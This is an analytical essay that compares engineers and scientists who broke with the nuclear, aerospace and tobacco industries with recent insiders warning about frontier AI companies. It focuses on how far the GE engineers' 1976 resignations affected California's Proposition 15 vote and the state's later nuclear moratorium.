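# Engineers and scientists who broke with the nuclear, aerospace and tobacco industries, as precedents for AI insiders

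## The defectors and the question asked of them

Since 2024, several researchers and managers have left leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies and warned the public about the companies' technology. Commentators often compare them with engineers and scientists who broke with the nuclear, aerospace and tobacco industries in earlier decades. They usually assume that those earlier insiders changed what happened and that a warning from inside an AI company can work the same way.

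An *insider* is someone who works or worked for the organisation whose conduct or product is in question. A *defector* is an insider who publicly breaks with that organisation or its industry, by resigning or testifying against it. A *whistleblower* is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, such as a regulator or legislator, whether or not the insider leaves. Many people are both, but an employee who quietly hands a file to an inspector and goes back to work is a whistleblower but not a defector.

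### The five groups

On 2 February 1976, three middle managers in General Electric's nuclear energy division in San Jose, California, resigned together. Gregory Minor had been responsible for designing safety and control systems, Richard Hubbard had designed control rooms, and Dale Bridenbaugh had headed an industry group that reviewed devices for containing radiation. According to TIME's *The San Jose Three*, they announced to the press that they would work full time for a measure on California's June ballot to curb construction of new reactors.

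Morton Thiokol made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. On the night of 27 January 1986, its engineers argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning because cold stiffened the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints between rocket segments. Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026) recounts that Thiokol's executives at first agreed, then overruled the engineers after NASA officials pushed back. All seven people aboard died shortly after lift-off.

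Jeffrey Wigand was head of research at Brown & Williamson, the third-largest American tobacco company, from 1989 until it fired him in March 1993. He later told a federal regulator, a television programme and lawyers in a Mississippi lawsuit that the company's executives knew nicotine was addictive but denied it in public. Victor DeNoble, a scientist who tested nicotine and related compounds on rats at Philip Morris between 1980 and 1984, testified to Congress in April 1994.

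Between 2019 and 2024, current and former Boeing employees complained to regulators, Congress and the press about how the company designed and built its airliners. Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, drew wide attention to these complaints.

The most recent group comes from the frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* lists nine people who left OpenAI or Anthropic between 2024 and September 2026. Most resigned, and many voiced concern about the pace of development or the state of safety work. The latest, Jacob Coxon, said on leaving Anthropic that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

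### One word for several acts

Reporters at the time described some of these people as defectors. TIME called the General Electric resignations a "defection", and the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says* described Wigand as the tobacco industry's "highest-profile defector". The word suggests someone who chose both to change sides and when to do it. That description fits the General Electric engineers well, but it fits several of the others poorly.

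Minor, Hubbard and Bridenbaugh resigned to campaign, and made their public statement at the same time, four months before the vote they hoped to influence. They said they had told their superiors of their doubts, but a General Electric spokesman insisted that they had never raised any broad concern about their work or about nuclear power. In his column *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader announced that the three would appear before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on 18 February, with a fourth engineer who had just resigned from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal body that licenses reactors.

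The Thiokol engineers did almost everything in a different order. Six months before the launch, Roger Boisjoly, a member of the company's task force on the seals, warned in a memo that the seal problem could cost lives. The day before the launch, he and colleagues including Bob Ebeling and Brian Russell took their objection to the managers who could delay it. They lost the argument but did not go outside the company, and they broke publicly with its account only after the accident. At a closed hearing on 10 February 1986, a NASA official told the presidential commission investigating the disaster that everyone had concluded the forecast temperatures posed no problem. Allan McDonald, the engineers' immediate supervisor, spoke up from the back of the room to say that Thiokol had recommended in writing against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit.

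McDonald did not resign. On 25 February he told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident under oath that he still worked for Morton Thiokol, as he had for a little over 26 years. He later ran the redesign of the rocket joints. He counts as a defector only because he testified against his employer's decision, so a definition that required leaving would exclude him. Boisjoly was also still employed there when he testified. Colleagues and managers then shunned him, according to UMass Lowell's *Roger Boisjoly '60 Warned NASA of Potential Danger to the Space Shuttle*, and the company took him off space projects. Such treatment is *retaliation*, a term that covers dismissal, demotion, lawsuits, investigation and smears directed at someone for speaking.

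Brown & Williamson dismissed Wigand, citing poor performance and poor communication skills; he linked the dismissal to his objections to coumarin, a flavouring he considered carcinogenic. According to FRONTLINE's *Jeffrey Wigand*, the company then sued him for discussing his severance terms with a colleague, and he settled by signing a lifelong confidentiality agreement. He began talking to the Food and Drug Administration after he saw his former chief executive tell Congress that nicotine was not addictive. The gap was longer for DeNoble, who had been out of Philip Morris for about ten years when the agency contacted him. In *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, he recalled telling its investigators that a secrecy agreement bound him.

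These differences are likely to affect how much weight an audience gives the speaker. Someone who gives up a good salary to speak has shown that the belief is sincere, though that is no evidence that it is correct. A company can easily reply that an employee it dismissed bears a grudge, and Brown & Williamson's lawyers made full use of this argument against Wigand. An engineer who is still employed has current knowledge and no obvious motive to exaggerate, but has the most to lose. The AI insiders on NDTV's list include both people who resigned and two researchers whom OpenAI dismissed for leaking confidential information, in circumstances that remain disputed.

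### Changing minds and changing rules

*Persuasive effect* is the change in what voters, officials or colleagues believe that would not have happened without the insider. *Policy effect* is the change in law, regulation, design or company practice that would not have happened without the insider. Neither is reliable evidence of the other, as the California campaign of 1976 shows. Voters rejected the measure by two to one on 8 June, but Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976) records that six days earlier the state legislature had enacted three bills on nuclear power, two of which made new plants conditional on progress with spent fuel and radioactive waste.

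The legislature acted before the vote, not in response to the result. Environmental Law Reporter suggested that the bills might even have helped defeat the measure by convincing undecided voters that its harsher restrictions were premature. If so, any pressure the campaign put on legislators reduced its own support at the polls.

Insiders can also persuade their managers without changing the outcome. The Thiokol engineers convinced their executives on the night of 27 January, and the company officially advised NASA to wait, but the executives withdrew that advice the same night.

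Whom each defector was trying to persuade also matters. A vote count measures public opinion, but Minor's resignation letter was partly an appeal to his own profession. In the letter, which a New Zealand student newspaper printed in full that September, Minor (1976) wrote that he was sure others in the industry shared his concerns, and that he hoped his decision would make them stop and consider. McDonald, by contrast, needed to convince only the members of one commission.

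### What would have happened anyway

Both definitions depend on the words "would not have happened without the insider". Applying them requires comparing what happened with a counterfactual, an unobserved course of events in which the same company and the same legislature carry on but the engineer stays silent. Without that comparison, an insider gets credit for everything that happened afterwards.

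The California measure was already on the ballot when the three engineers resigned to support it, so there would have been a campaign and a vote without them. Legislators elsewhere did not need engineers from General Electric to interest them in the subject either. In 1975, Vermont passed a law requiring both houses of its legislature to approve any new nuclear plant, and Oregon passed a broader law on power plant safety. The three may still have influenced California's bills, but the passage of the bills is weak evidence of this until someone can connect the two, for example through legislators who changed their position after hearing the engineers.

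The *Challenger* accident would have led to an inquiry whatever the engineers did, because seven people had died while schoolchildren across the country watched. McDonald changed what the commission knew about the launch decision, or perhaps only how early it learned the truth. Thiokol had faxed its charts and recommendation to two NASA centres the night before the launch, so investigators could have found a paper record. Boisjoly and Ebeling also described the argument to reporters from NPR, the American public radio network, which broadcast their account on 20 February without naming them. But the first NASA witness to describe the teleconference had left out the engineers' objection, and the commission had moved on. A less stubborn commission might have accepted that version.

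An honest estimate will therefore often be a range, and it may well differ between the two effects. An insider may have little influence on whether a government acts but considerable influence on when it acts or which remedy it picks.

### Hidden facts and contested dangers

Insiders also differ in what they disclose. Some reveal a *concealed fact*, something the organisation knows but hides or denies, and that documents or other witnesses can confirm. Others offer a *disputed risk judgment*, an estimate of danger on which informed people disagree despite having much the same evidence.

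Wigand's central charge was that Brown & Williamson had concealed a fact. He told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that people inside the company commonly described their business as nicotine delivery, despite what its chief executive had sworn to Congress. Senator Lautenberg, who placed the transcript in the Congressional Record, was careful to call these statements allegations in *Open Tobacco Hearings Are Needed* (Lautenberg, 1996), and the company denied them. But a paralegal had already carried thousands of pages out of the company's law firm, and scientists at the University of California had published articles on their contents. Anyone could therefore check Wigand's claims against the files without trusting him or understanding the pharmacology of nicotine.

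Minor's letter is mostly a judgment about risk. He wrote that reactors, the fuel cycle and waste storage were unsafe, and that "we cannot prevent major accidents or acts of sabotage". He accused the industry of trying to "confuse and whitewash" the issues, but he pointed to no hidden test result or suppressed report. One event that had shaken him, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in March 1975, was public knowledge, and TIME observed that the three offered no new arguments. Other engineers knew about the fire and still thought reactors were acceptably safe. No internal General Electric document could have settled the disagreement. An insider in this position offers an expert opinion, which listeners have to weigh against the opinions of other experts.

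The Challenger case involved both a judgment about risk and a question of fact. Before the launch, the Thiokol engineers had to judge the risk from imperfect data. Hot gas had leaked past a seal on a flight launched at 75 degrees as well as on cold ones, although the damage in the cold was much worse. NASA officials objected that the engineers could not prove the seals would fail. Forty years later, Russell told an NPR reporter, in an article carried by Michigan Public, that "it's impossible to prove that it's unsafe", because his side could show only that the risk had gone up. After the accident, whether the engineers had objected was a question of fact, and their written recommendation showed that they had. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the people who made the final launch decision had not known about that recommendation or the engineers'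 continued opposition.

The distinction also determines how a warning can be *vindicated*, meaning shown by later events or findings to have been substantially right. When someone reports a concealed fact, a document can prove them right before any further harm occurs. For a disputed risk, the clearest proof is often the accident itself, as it was for Boisjoly and his colleagues. Coxon's warning about the end of the decade concerns a disputed risk, but other people leaving AI companies have made claims about their employers' conduct that records could confirm or refute.

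The first question about all five groups is how much they changed what others believed and what governments and companies did, beyond what would have happened without them. The second is which of the conditions that helped or hindered them also hold for AI.

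## Three views of what the precedents show

Writers who look to the earlier insiders for guidance on AI draw three conclusions. Some think insiders have earned a serious hearing and legal protection (the insider view). Others give most of the credit to accidents, internal documents and courts (the institutional view). Still others give reasons to think the comparison with AI is misleading (the sceptical view). Few of these writers defend a whole view. Most offer one or two premises, and some offer premises for more than one view.

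### The insider view

Ralph Nader, who had publicised the General Electric resignations in 1976, stated the general case decades later in Scientific American's *When Engineers Become Whistleblowers*. He recalled a conference of whistleblowers from companies, government and unions that he had convened in 1971, when critics dismissed such people as malcontents. Nader thought them "courageous, accurate, morally right, and willing to lose everything". Together with more recent writing on AI, his case amounts to this argument:

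1. People inside an organisation are often the first to see a danger in its work, and sometimes the only ones.
2. Speaking up exposes them to retaliation and rarely pays, so those who do it generally mean what they say.
3. Insiders who spoke up in the past have often been right.

Conclusion: officials and the public should give insiders' warnings great weight, and the law should protect the people who make them.

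The claim about access has the most support. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) says that AI companies hold substantial private information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, with only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with anyone else. Eleven of the letter's thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. In *Call on AI Companies*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, argued that employees are often the first, and potentially the only, people in a position to notice dangerous developments or safety shortcuts. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell backed its campaign, which asks companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies.

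In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found that between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers they examined suffered retaliation, and between 43 and 57 per cent damaged their careers by speaking out. They give ranges because the public record lacks this information for some cases. At least 87 per cent appeared to act partly for moral reasons, and 27 per cent partly for money. All thirty cases were well known, so the figures may not hold for whistleblowers in general.

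Evidence that insiders have often been right is harder to find. Nader was vouching for people he had invited. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) cites a 2007 report by the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, which credited whistleblowers with detecting 43 per cent of fraud cases in private corporations and professional auditors with 19 per cent. Those percentages cover only known frauds, so they do not show what share of accusations was true, and they concern concealed facts rather than disputed risks.

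The two halves of the conclusion therefore need different support. Hilton and colleagues asked for the freedom to give warnings, including release from *non-disparagement agreements*, contract terms that forbid present or former employees to criticise the company. They cited no earlier case and did not ask readers to believe every warning. Their request makes sense even if many warnings prove wrong, because nobody can check a claim without hearing it. Giving the warnings great weight, however, does require a good track record.

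### The institutional view

Tobacco supplies most of the evidence for the institutional view, whose argument runs as follows:

1. Companies know more than outsiders about the dangers of their products, and they may profit from keeping that knowledge private.
2. A company can discredit or outspend a single witness, but it cannot easily disown its own records.
3. In the best-known cases, officials acted after an accident, a leak of documents or a lawsuit had put the facts on record.

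Conclusion: accidents, documents and courts made the difference, and individual insiders mattered mainly as a route to them.

While the fight was still going on, Time's *Tobacco Blues* (1996) reported that lawsuits and earlier whistleblowers had uncovered thirty years of internal papers that appeared "more damning than any single witness". Antismoking advocates believed they now had the advantage even if Wigand vanished the next day.

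Researchers who study the tobacco industry give a similar account. Smith and McDaniel (2016), in *The Policy Dystopia Model*, write that a new view of the industry's operations came from company papers leaked in 1994 and from millions more documents released through a 1998 settlement between the companies and state attorneys general. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, tobacco control, the effort to reduce smoking through policy, changed direction in 1995, when the first research on industry documents appeared. Rotman, Ballweg and Gray (2022), in *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts*, add that documents from state lawsuits informed a federal court's 2006 ruling that tobacco companies had repeatedly broken racketeering law. Scholars who work from these documents every day have some reason to rate them highly,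 but the court had no stake in their importance.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) applies this reading to AI. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024 to guide California's approach to AI. Its history of tobacco begins with 1950s research linking smoking to lung cancer. The companies confirmed the harm in their own studies, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty and lobbied successfully to limit the first compulsory warning, in 1966, to a single line on the packet. Lawsuits eventually exposed the internal evidence. Under the 1998 settlement, the companies owed an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

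Neither Wigand nor any other insider appears in that history. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from it that governments should make companies disclose what they know about risk, and that independent bodies should verify it. They also support protection for whistleblowers, as one instrument among several. They point out that existing protections mostly cover breaches of the law, whereas a company could release an AI model in violation of its own safety policy without breaking any law.

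*Reflections on safety* (2024), an essay on the OECD's website by a former spacecraft test engineer, gives a similar reading of the *Challenger* disaster. It mentions the Thiokol engineers' objection only briefly, and draws its lessons for AI developers from the schedule pressure, poor understanding of the technology and weak safety culture that the presidential commission exposed after the accident. However, one comparison in the essay also supports the insider view. NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000, while engineers had put it at 1 in 100. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 missions, so the engineers were far closer.

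The main difficulty for the institutional view is time. The 1998 settlement came more than forty years after the strong evidence on smoking, and Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe a public health crisis that lasted decades. An insider who brings documents out even a few years early may save many lives, so being "mainly a route" to documents is still an important role. Institutions also don't reliably learn the right lesson from accidents. NASA had the booster joints redesigned after *Challenger*, but the essay blames the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 on a safety culture that was still flawed.

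### The sceptical view

The argument against using the precedents at all has three premises:

1. Famous insiders are often famous because events vindicated them, so their record exaggerates how often insiders are right.
2. They mostly reported things that a document or an accident could confirm, whereas AI insiders mostly forecast harms that have not yet happened.
3. AI companies may have different motives from tobacco and oil companies, and the technology is harder for any one government to contain.

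Conclusion: the record of famous insiders is a poor guide to whether AI warnings are right, or to what they will achieve.

Beri and Baker concede that their own study has the sampling problem, since it includes only whistleblowers whose disclosures succeeded. They still think the cases are useful for designing a whistleblower office, so they accept a premise of the sceptical view but not its conclusion.

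The complaint about forecasts comes from the technology journalist Casey Newton. In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), published the same day as the Right to Warn letter, he wrote that anyone hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed. He found one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage, from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the letter's organisers. Kokotajlo said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Newton objected that people who sign such letters don't connect their general alarm to particular products and decisions. He preferred a 165-page paper published the same day by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, but called its hypotheses "untestable (for now)".

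Newton described himself as naturally sympathetic to people who warn of problems that have not happened yet, and he thought AI employees should be able to speak openly. He also reported the signatories' explanation that their contracts prevented them from giving more detail. One would expect a letter with so little detail from people with nothing specific to report, but also from people whose former employer could punish them for disclosing specifics.

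Later disclosures have been more specific. In March 2026 AIWI published summaries of sixteen anonymous cases from the preceding twelve months. In one, safety evaluations of flagship models had reportedly shrunk from months to days. Another included a claim that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed no reports in 2024 with the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material. The clearing house's records could confirm or refute that claim. AIWI did not ask the companies to corroborate any of the accounts, so for now they are allegations about past events rather than forecasts.

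Forecasts can also be good evidence. Bommasani and colleagues observe that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode. A forecast can also be the fact a company conceals. They describe how ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future global warming with considerable accuracy while the company called such projections speculative in public.

Bommasani and colleagues also wrote that they did not mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives of the tobacco and oil companies in their case studies. They noted that many AI companies had acknowledged the need for transparency and published safety frameworks, although it was not yet clear whether their conduct would match. They also pointed out that a government can regulate cigarettes within its own market, while computing crosses borders. A smoker can also reduce the danger by quitting, but nobody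 can opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole.

This disclaimer weakens some uses of the tobacco precedent more than others. Anyone who expects to find a hidden file proving that an AI company lied is assuming the company had a motive to deceive. The case for compulsory disclosure depends only on companies knowing things that outsiders do not, which can be true of honest companies too.

### Evidence that would decide between them

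The best way to test whether defectors move public opinion would be to poll people who had heard an insider and people who had not, asking both groups the same question before and after the insider spoke. If opinion moved only among those who had heard the insider, that would support the insider view. An election result alone cannot show whether the insider moved opinion, because voters also hear advertisements, news and the other side's experts.

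Testing whether testimony works without documents or an accident requires insiders who had little else to offer. The General Electric engineers come close, since they revealed no hidden report and no reactor disaster followed their resignations that spring. If legislators changed course because of what the three said, the institutional view is too strong. The tobacco case is harder to interpret because witnesses and documents emerged within a few years of each other, so we need to know what officials and lawyers had already decided before Wigand spoke. Some of his allies thought he added something the documents could not. Scott Ballin of the Coalition on Smoking OR Health told Time that Wigand could "personalize the story" and give firsthand evidence of the industry's motives.

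Readers can test how checkable a warning is by trying to verify any concealed facts it alleges. For AI, the most useful evidence would be what former OpenAI employees said after the company loosened its agreements, as it told reporters in 2024 it was doing. Specific, accurate disclosures would suggest that contracts had been the obstacle, while continued vagueness would support Newton's complaint.

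The two sides disagree more deeply about institutions because they see the insider's job differently. Cortese and colleagues argue that as federal oversight of AI shrinks, insiders may be the only people left to expose its risks, and so substitute for a regulator. On the institutional view, a disclosure achieves little unless some institution can compel documents, hold hearings or impose penalties. Comparing similar disclosures made to institutions with and without these powers would help settle this. AIWI credits all six of its named whistleblowers with some effect on their companies, but it counts greater public scrutiny as an effect. It finds that only two influenced legislation: Kokotajlo, together with the Right to Warn letter, and Frances Haugen, formerly of Facebook.

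Whether the famous cases are a fair sample depends on how many insiders gave warnings that turned out to be wrong. Researchers can't get that number from lists of notable whistleblowers, but they could get it from a regulator's complete file of safety complaints over several years, if investigators had followed up each complaint and recorded what they found. The share of complaints that proved correct would be the *base rate* for insider warnings of that kind. A high base rate would answer the objection that the insider view counts only the warnings that proved correct, at least for dangers that an inspector can check on site.

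## The General Electric engineers and California's 1976 nuclear vote

Minor, Hubbard and Bridenbaugh tried to influence California's 1976 nuclear vote. Their side lost badly, and the restrictions that California did adopt came from its legislature. The result does not show how much effect the three engineers had, even though a decision with a fixed date, a published text and an official count should make their effect easier to measure than that of an engineer at a hearing or a scientist in a lawsuit.

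### How the three planned their departure

In December 1975 the three engineers decided to resign, but they stayed in their jobs for about two more months. TIME reported that they knew leaving could help the campaign against nuclear power. They planned their announcement for the greatest effect with the help of James Burch, president of Project Survival, a citizens' group urging Californians to vote against nuclear power in June 1976.

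All four men belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a Californian organisation that aimed to strengthen human relationships and teach its members a reverence for life. Bridenbaugh admitted that its classes and discussions might have "sensitized" him and the others to the hazards of nuclear plants. According to TIME, some scientists suspected that the timing was political, but nobody doubted that the men were sincere.

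If engineers in three different jobs reach the same conclusion independently, they provide three pieces of evidence. These three had discussed reactor safety in the same group and arranged to leave together, so the second and third resignations should count for less to an outsider, though this has no bearing on whether reactors were safe.

Minor's letter covered much more than his work as manager of advanced control and instrumentation. He recalled his early days at Hanford, the federal plutonium works in Washington State, and his wife's shock at finding a container for urine samples on the family's doorstep. He predicted that more reactors would use up the limited supply of uranium and force the country to turn to plutonium fuel, with greater dangers of genetic damage and terrorism. He wrote that the industry's opposition to the ballot measure had dismayed him and that he was confident an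 informed public would decide against nuclear power.

The three men also objected to American plans to sell reactors to Israel, Egypt and South Africa, and India's test of an atomic bomb had disturbed them. Their jobs gave them no special knowledge of those subjects. But safety systems were Minor's own field, and the Browns Ferry fire had shaken him. "I thought we had built in overkill," he said of those systems.

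General Electric officials replied that hundreds of people in the nuclear industry were convinced that engineers could design safe reactors. That was probably true, but a count of people still working in an industry will always favour it, because those who lose confidence tend to leave. TIME expected the resignations to impress the public anyway, given the men's technical reputations. The magazine had no reason to flatter the defectors, since it considered nuclear power one of the country's best hopes for meeting its energy needs. Still, this was a prediction published within days of the resignations.

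### What Proposition 15 would have done

Proposition 15, also called the Nuclear Safeguards Initiative, was a citizens' initiative, a proposed law that reaches the ballot by petition and takes effect if a majority approves it. It would have made a nuclear plant a permitted use of land in California only on two conditions, with penalties that grew over time. Environmental Law Reporter and the official summary in *Nuclear Power Plants* (1976) describe how it would have worked:

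1. **Liability.** A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, limited liability for a nuclear accident to $560 million. Within a year, Congress had to remove that limit or plant operators had to waive it, and victims had to have an assurance of full compensation.
2. **Safety and waste.** By a two-thirds vote, the legislature had to find that safety systems worked, on the evidence of comprehensive tests of similar systems in actual operation. It also had to find that operators could store radioactive waste with no reasonable chance of a harmful escape. Legislators had three years to judge whether plants could reasonably meet these standards and five years to complete the process.
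3. **Penalties.** If the liability limit remained after one year, or legislators had made no favourable judgment after three, existing plants could run at no more than 60 per cent of their licensed power and nobody could build new ones. If the conditions remained unmet after five years, existing plants had to cut output by a further 10 per cent each year.

Environmental Law Reporter calculated that applying these rules in full would have prevented any new construction from starting after June 1979 and ended nuclear power in the state by June 1987. *Special Report*, an article from before the vote, lists three nuclear plants in operation in California, four under construction and 24 planned.

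Supporters described the measure as a set of safety rules, and opponents called it a shutdown in disguise. The text gave the opponents a good argument. California could not remove a federal liability limit by itself, and Congress had kept the limit as recently as December 1975, when it amended the Price-Anderson Act by an overwhelming majority. According to Environmental Law Reporter, a waiver by the utilities would also be legally difficult. Even if Congress had cooperated, a little over a third of California's legislators could have closed every plant in the state by withholding their votes.

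### The campaign and the count

Voters heard from many scientists besides the three engineers. The state's *California ballot pamphlet* (1976) carried arguments for and against each measure, with rebuttals. Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate at the University of California, San Diego, signed the argument for Proposition 15 along with the presidents of the Sierra Club and a local electrical workers' union. Robert Hofstadter, a Nobel laureate in physics at Stanford, signed the argument against it. His co-signers were Ruth Yaffe, a professor of chemistry at San Jose State University, and Jack McKee, a professor of environmental engineering at the California Institute of Technology. None of the General Electric engineers signed either argument.

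Opponents of the measure argued that regulation was already more than strict enough, that no one had yet died from the operation of a nuclear power plant, and that building more plants would create jobs. They also argued that the public and its elected representatives could not understand nuclear safety. Supporters said that because the experts disagreed so sharply, the public should make the decision instead of technicians.

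The resignations suited that argument. Voters only had to notice that qualified people disagreed, not decide that Minor was right and Hofstadter wrong, and three managers resigning from General Electric made the disagreement hard to miss. But voters who were unsure whom to believe could either choose caution about reactors or refuse to back a drastic law.

Utilities and nuclear manufacturers had about $7 million available, while the measure's supporters had about $1 million. An earlier initiative had limited campaign spending, but on 7 April the California Supreme Court struck down those limits as a violation of free speech. The same month, the federal Energy Research and Development Administration shipped nearly 80,000 pro-nuclear pamphlets to California, which made members of Congress suspect that the agency was taking sides. Time described the campaign as a "mudslinging match" that had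 confused the issue, and reported incidents of vandalism.

On 8 June, the measure lost by 4,048,355 votes to 1,950,430, or 67.5 per cent to 32.5 per cent. Pacific Gas and Electric, one of the state's largest utilities, explained the result in *California's Proposition 15* (1976). By its account, a record 70 per cent of voters took part, and 97 per cent of those voted on the nuclear question. The company thought voters had found the measure too drastic. It said opponents had stressed the higher costs, lost jobs and worse sources of power that would follow from closing plants and giving up the nuclear option, while supporters had suffered from weak management and inconsistent messages. Pacific Gas and Electric was not neutral, and at least in the published abstract, it credited its own side's message and left out the seven-to-one difference in campaign money. But its claim that voters found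 the measure too drastic is plausible, given how the penalties worked.

### Did the resignations change votes?

About 1.05 million people would have had to switch sides to reverse the result, but the engineers could still have had a much smaller effect. If they won over one voter in fifty, or about 120,000 people, the measure would have lost by 69.5 per cent to 30.5 per cent without them. The official count does not show whether they won over that many people or none.

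Polls might better show whether the resignations changed public opinion, but neither TIME nor the abstracts of the two later voter studies report polls of Californians that used the same question shortly before and shortly after 2 February. TIME reported in February that the public favoured nuclear power by better than three to one in a recent poll, and the measure lost by only slightly more than two to one. The difference does not establish that the measure gained support after the resignations, because TIME did not identify the poll or its question, and someone could easily favour nuclear power and also want stricter rules for it.

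The larger of those studies was *Evaluating nuclear power* (Hensler and Hensler, 1979), from RAND, a research organisation in Santa Monica. It used a panel survey of more than 1,000 adults, in which interviewers questioned the same people more than once. The technical appendixes contain a questionnaire from before the election and another for a telephone survey afterwards. Such a survey could isolate the effect of the resignations only if the interviewers also asked who had heard of them.

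Most respondents knew very little about nuclear power plants, and those who knew more were about as likely to approve of them as those who knew less. Opposition came mainly from a consistent set of beliefs about the plants' risks. The belief most closely tied to a person's overall view was about how likely radioactive waste was to harm future generations. Hensler and Hensler found no strong links between attitudes to nuclear power and social background, and no sign that opposition was part of a well-defined ideology.

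These findings count against Minor's confidence that an informed public would reject nuclear power, since the better-informed respondents did not lean against it. They do not completely refute him, because he believed the industry was withholding the truth about its problems, and a respondent could score well on general knowledge without having heard his side. But if knowledge and approval were almost unrelated, an insider who offered mainly technical information was unlikely to change many votes. An insider who made people worry about waste might have done better, and Minor's letter mentioned wastes that would endanger health for thousands of generations.

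RAND's researchers also analysed how the campaign affected public opinion, but the abstract of their final report, *Evaluating nuclear power*, gives no figure for the effect. It states that two-thirds of the public supported continued nuclear development through 1978 and voted against the proposition accordingly. The executive summary adds that Californians' attitudes resembled those in national surveys. If opinion in California was typical and the vote closely matched it, the campaign probably produced no large net shift. The engineers could still have won some voters while the utilities' advertising won back a similar number. None of the study's abstracts mentions the engineers.

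The other study, *Voter attitudes on the 1976 California nuclear initiative* (1976), covered Sacramento County, where the measure lost by 60 to 40 per cent. It includes a chapter on where voters got their information and whom they found credible, where any effect of the resignations would most likely appear. Its abstract gives no results from that chapter and does not mention the engineers either. Because the survey took place after the election, it would have relied on voters' memories of what had persuaded them four months earlier.

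The Sacramento researchers did find a broad link between conservative politics and a vote against the measure. This seems to conflict with the RAND finding on ideology, though the two may be compatible, since one concerns votes in a single county and the other concerns opinions of nuclear power across the state. The measure lost by a much wider margin in southern California than in the north, where San Jose is. Local publicity about the engineers' resignations might have narrowed the margin in the north, but the link with conservatism suggests another explanation, since the north was more liberal than the south long before 1976.

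The engineers did not win a majority for the measure, and the available figures don't show how many votes they changed. They may have impressed the public, as TIME predicted, and still made little difference to the count.

### The three laws and the ban that followed

The bills the legislature passed on 2 June addressed some of the same issues as Proposition 15, but more mildly. One barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had identified a technology for reprocessing spent fuel, which means extracting its usable material. Another barred them until there was a demonstrated means of disposing of high-level radioactive waste. Under both bills, the state's energy commission had to make a finding for the legislature to review. The third bill only ordered a study of whether putting reactors underground or enclosing them in banks of earth would be effective and affordable.

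The bills exempted plants that already existed or were substantially complete by June 1976. They did not require tests of reactor safety systems or any change to federal liability law. Environmental Law Reporter wrote that they "offered a middle choice" for voters who wanted some restraint on nuclear power but thought the initiative too ambitious. But reprocessing technology was still many years from operation, so the laws could halt new plants, one of the initiative's aims, without affecting existing ones.

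That is largely what happened. In 1978 the state rejected plans for the Sundesert plant near Blythe, on which the developers had already spent $100 million. No one has made a major attempt to build a nuclear plant in California since. The exemption allowed the two reactors at Diablo Canyon, on the central coast, to begin operating in 1985 and 1987.

The laws also had to survive a court challenge. Under the doctrine of pre-emption, a state law is invalid if it intrudes on a field that Congress has reserved for the federal government. In 1971 a federal appeals court had held that states could not regulate the construction and operation of nuclear plants. Environmental Law Reporter expected the two conditional bans to survive anyway, partly because they did not mention reactor safety. In 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban tied to waste disposal, in a case Pacific Gas and Electric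 had brought against the energy commission. The justices held that radiation safety was a federal matter, but that states could decide whether they needed a nuclear plant and whether it made economic sense. They accepted California's explanation that a plant with nowhere to send its waste was a financial risk.

The stated reason for the ban therefore differed from the engineers' argument against nuclear power. If the legislature had instead cited Minor's central claim, that reactors were unsafe, the law would probably have been invalid.

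Fifty years after the vote, the ban is still in force and the United States still has no permanent disposal site for spent fuel. In February 2026 Lisa Calderon, a Democratic member of the state assembly, introduced a bill to exempt certain reactor designs, which would have effectively ended the ban, according to Nuclear News' *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* (2026). Opponents included the Sierra Club's California branch and the Union of Concerned Scientists. Davis Vanguard's *Environmental Groups Celebrate Defeat of AB 2647* (2026) reported that amendments replaced the exemption with a study days before the bill's first committee hearing in April. The revised bill requires the energy commission to assess by 1 July 2027 what advanced reactors could contribute and whether new plants could help meet the state's clean-energy goal at a reasonable cost,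 according to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026). GovBuddy's *Assembly Bill No. 2647* (2026) records that the assembly gave its final approval by 71 votes to 1 and that the governor signed the bill on 30 September.

Penn (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* that lawmakers now worry much less about spent fuel than about cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Much of the political concern that led to the ban has faded, but the ban remains because its condition has not been met and removing it would take a new law.

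### Who can claim credit for the laws

The ban has lasted half a century, which is a substantial policy effect, whoever brought it about. It may have stopped fewer than the 24 reactors planned in 1976, because utilities might have abandoned some of them anyway. Environmental Law Reporter was already writing that year about the poor economics of nuclear power.

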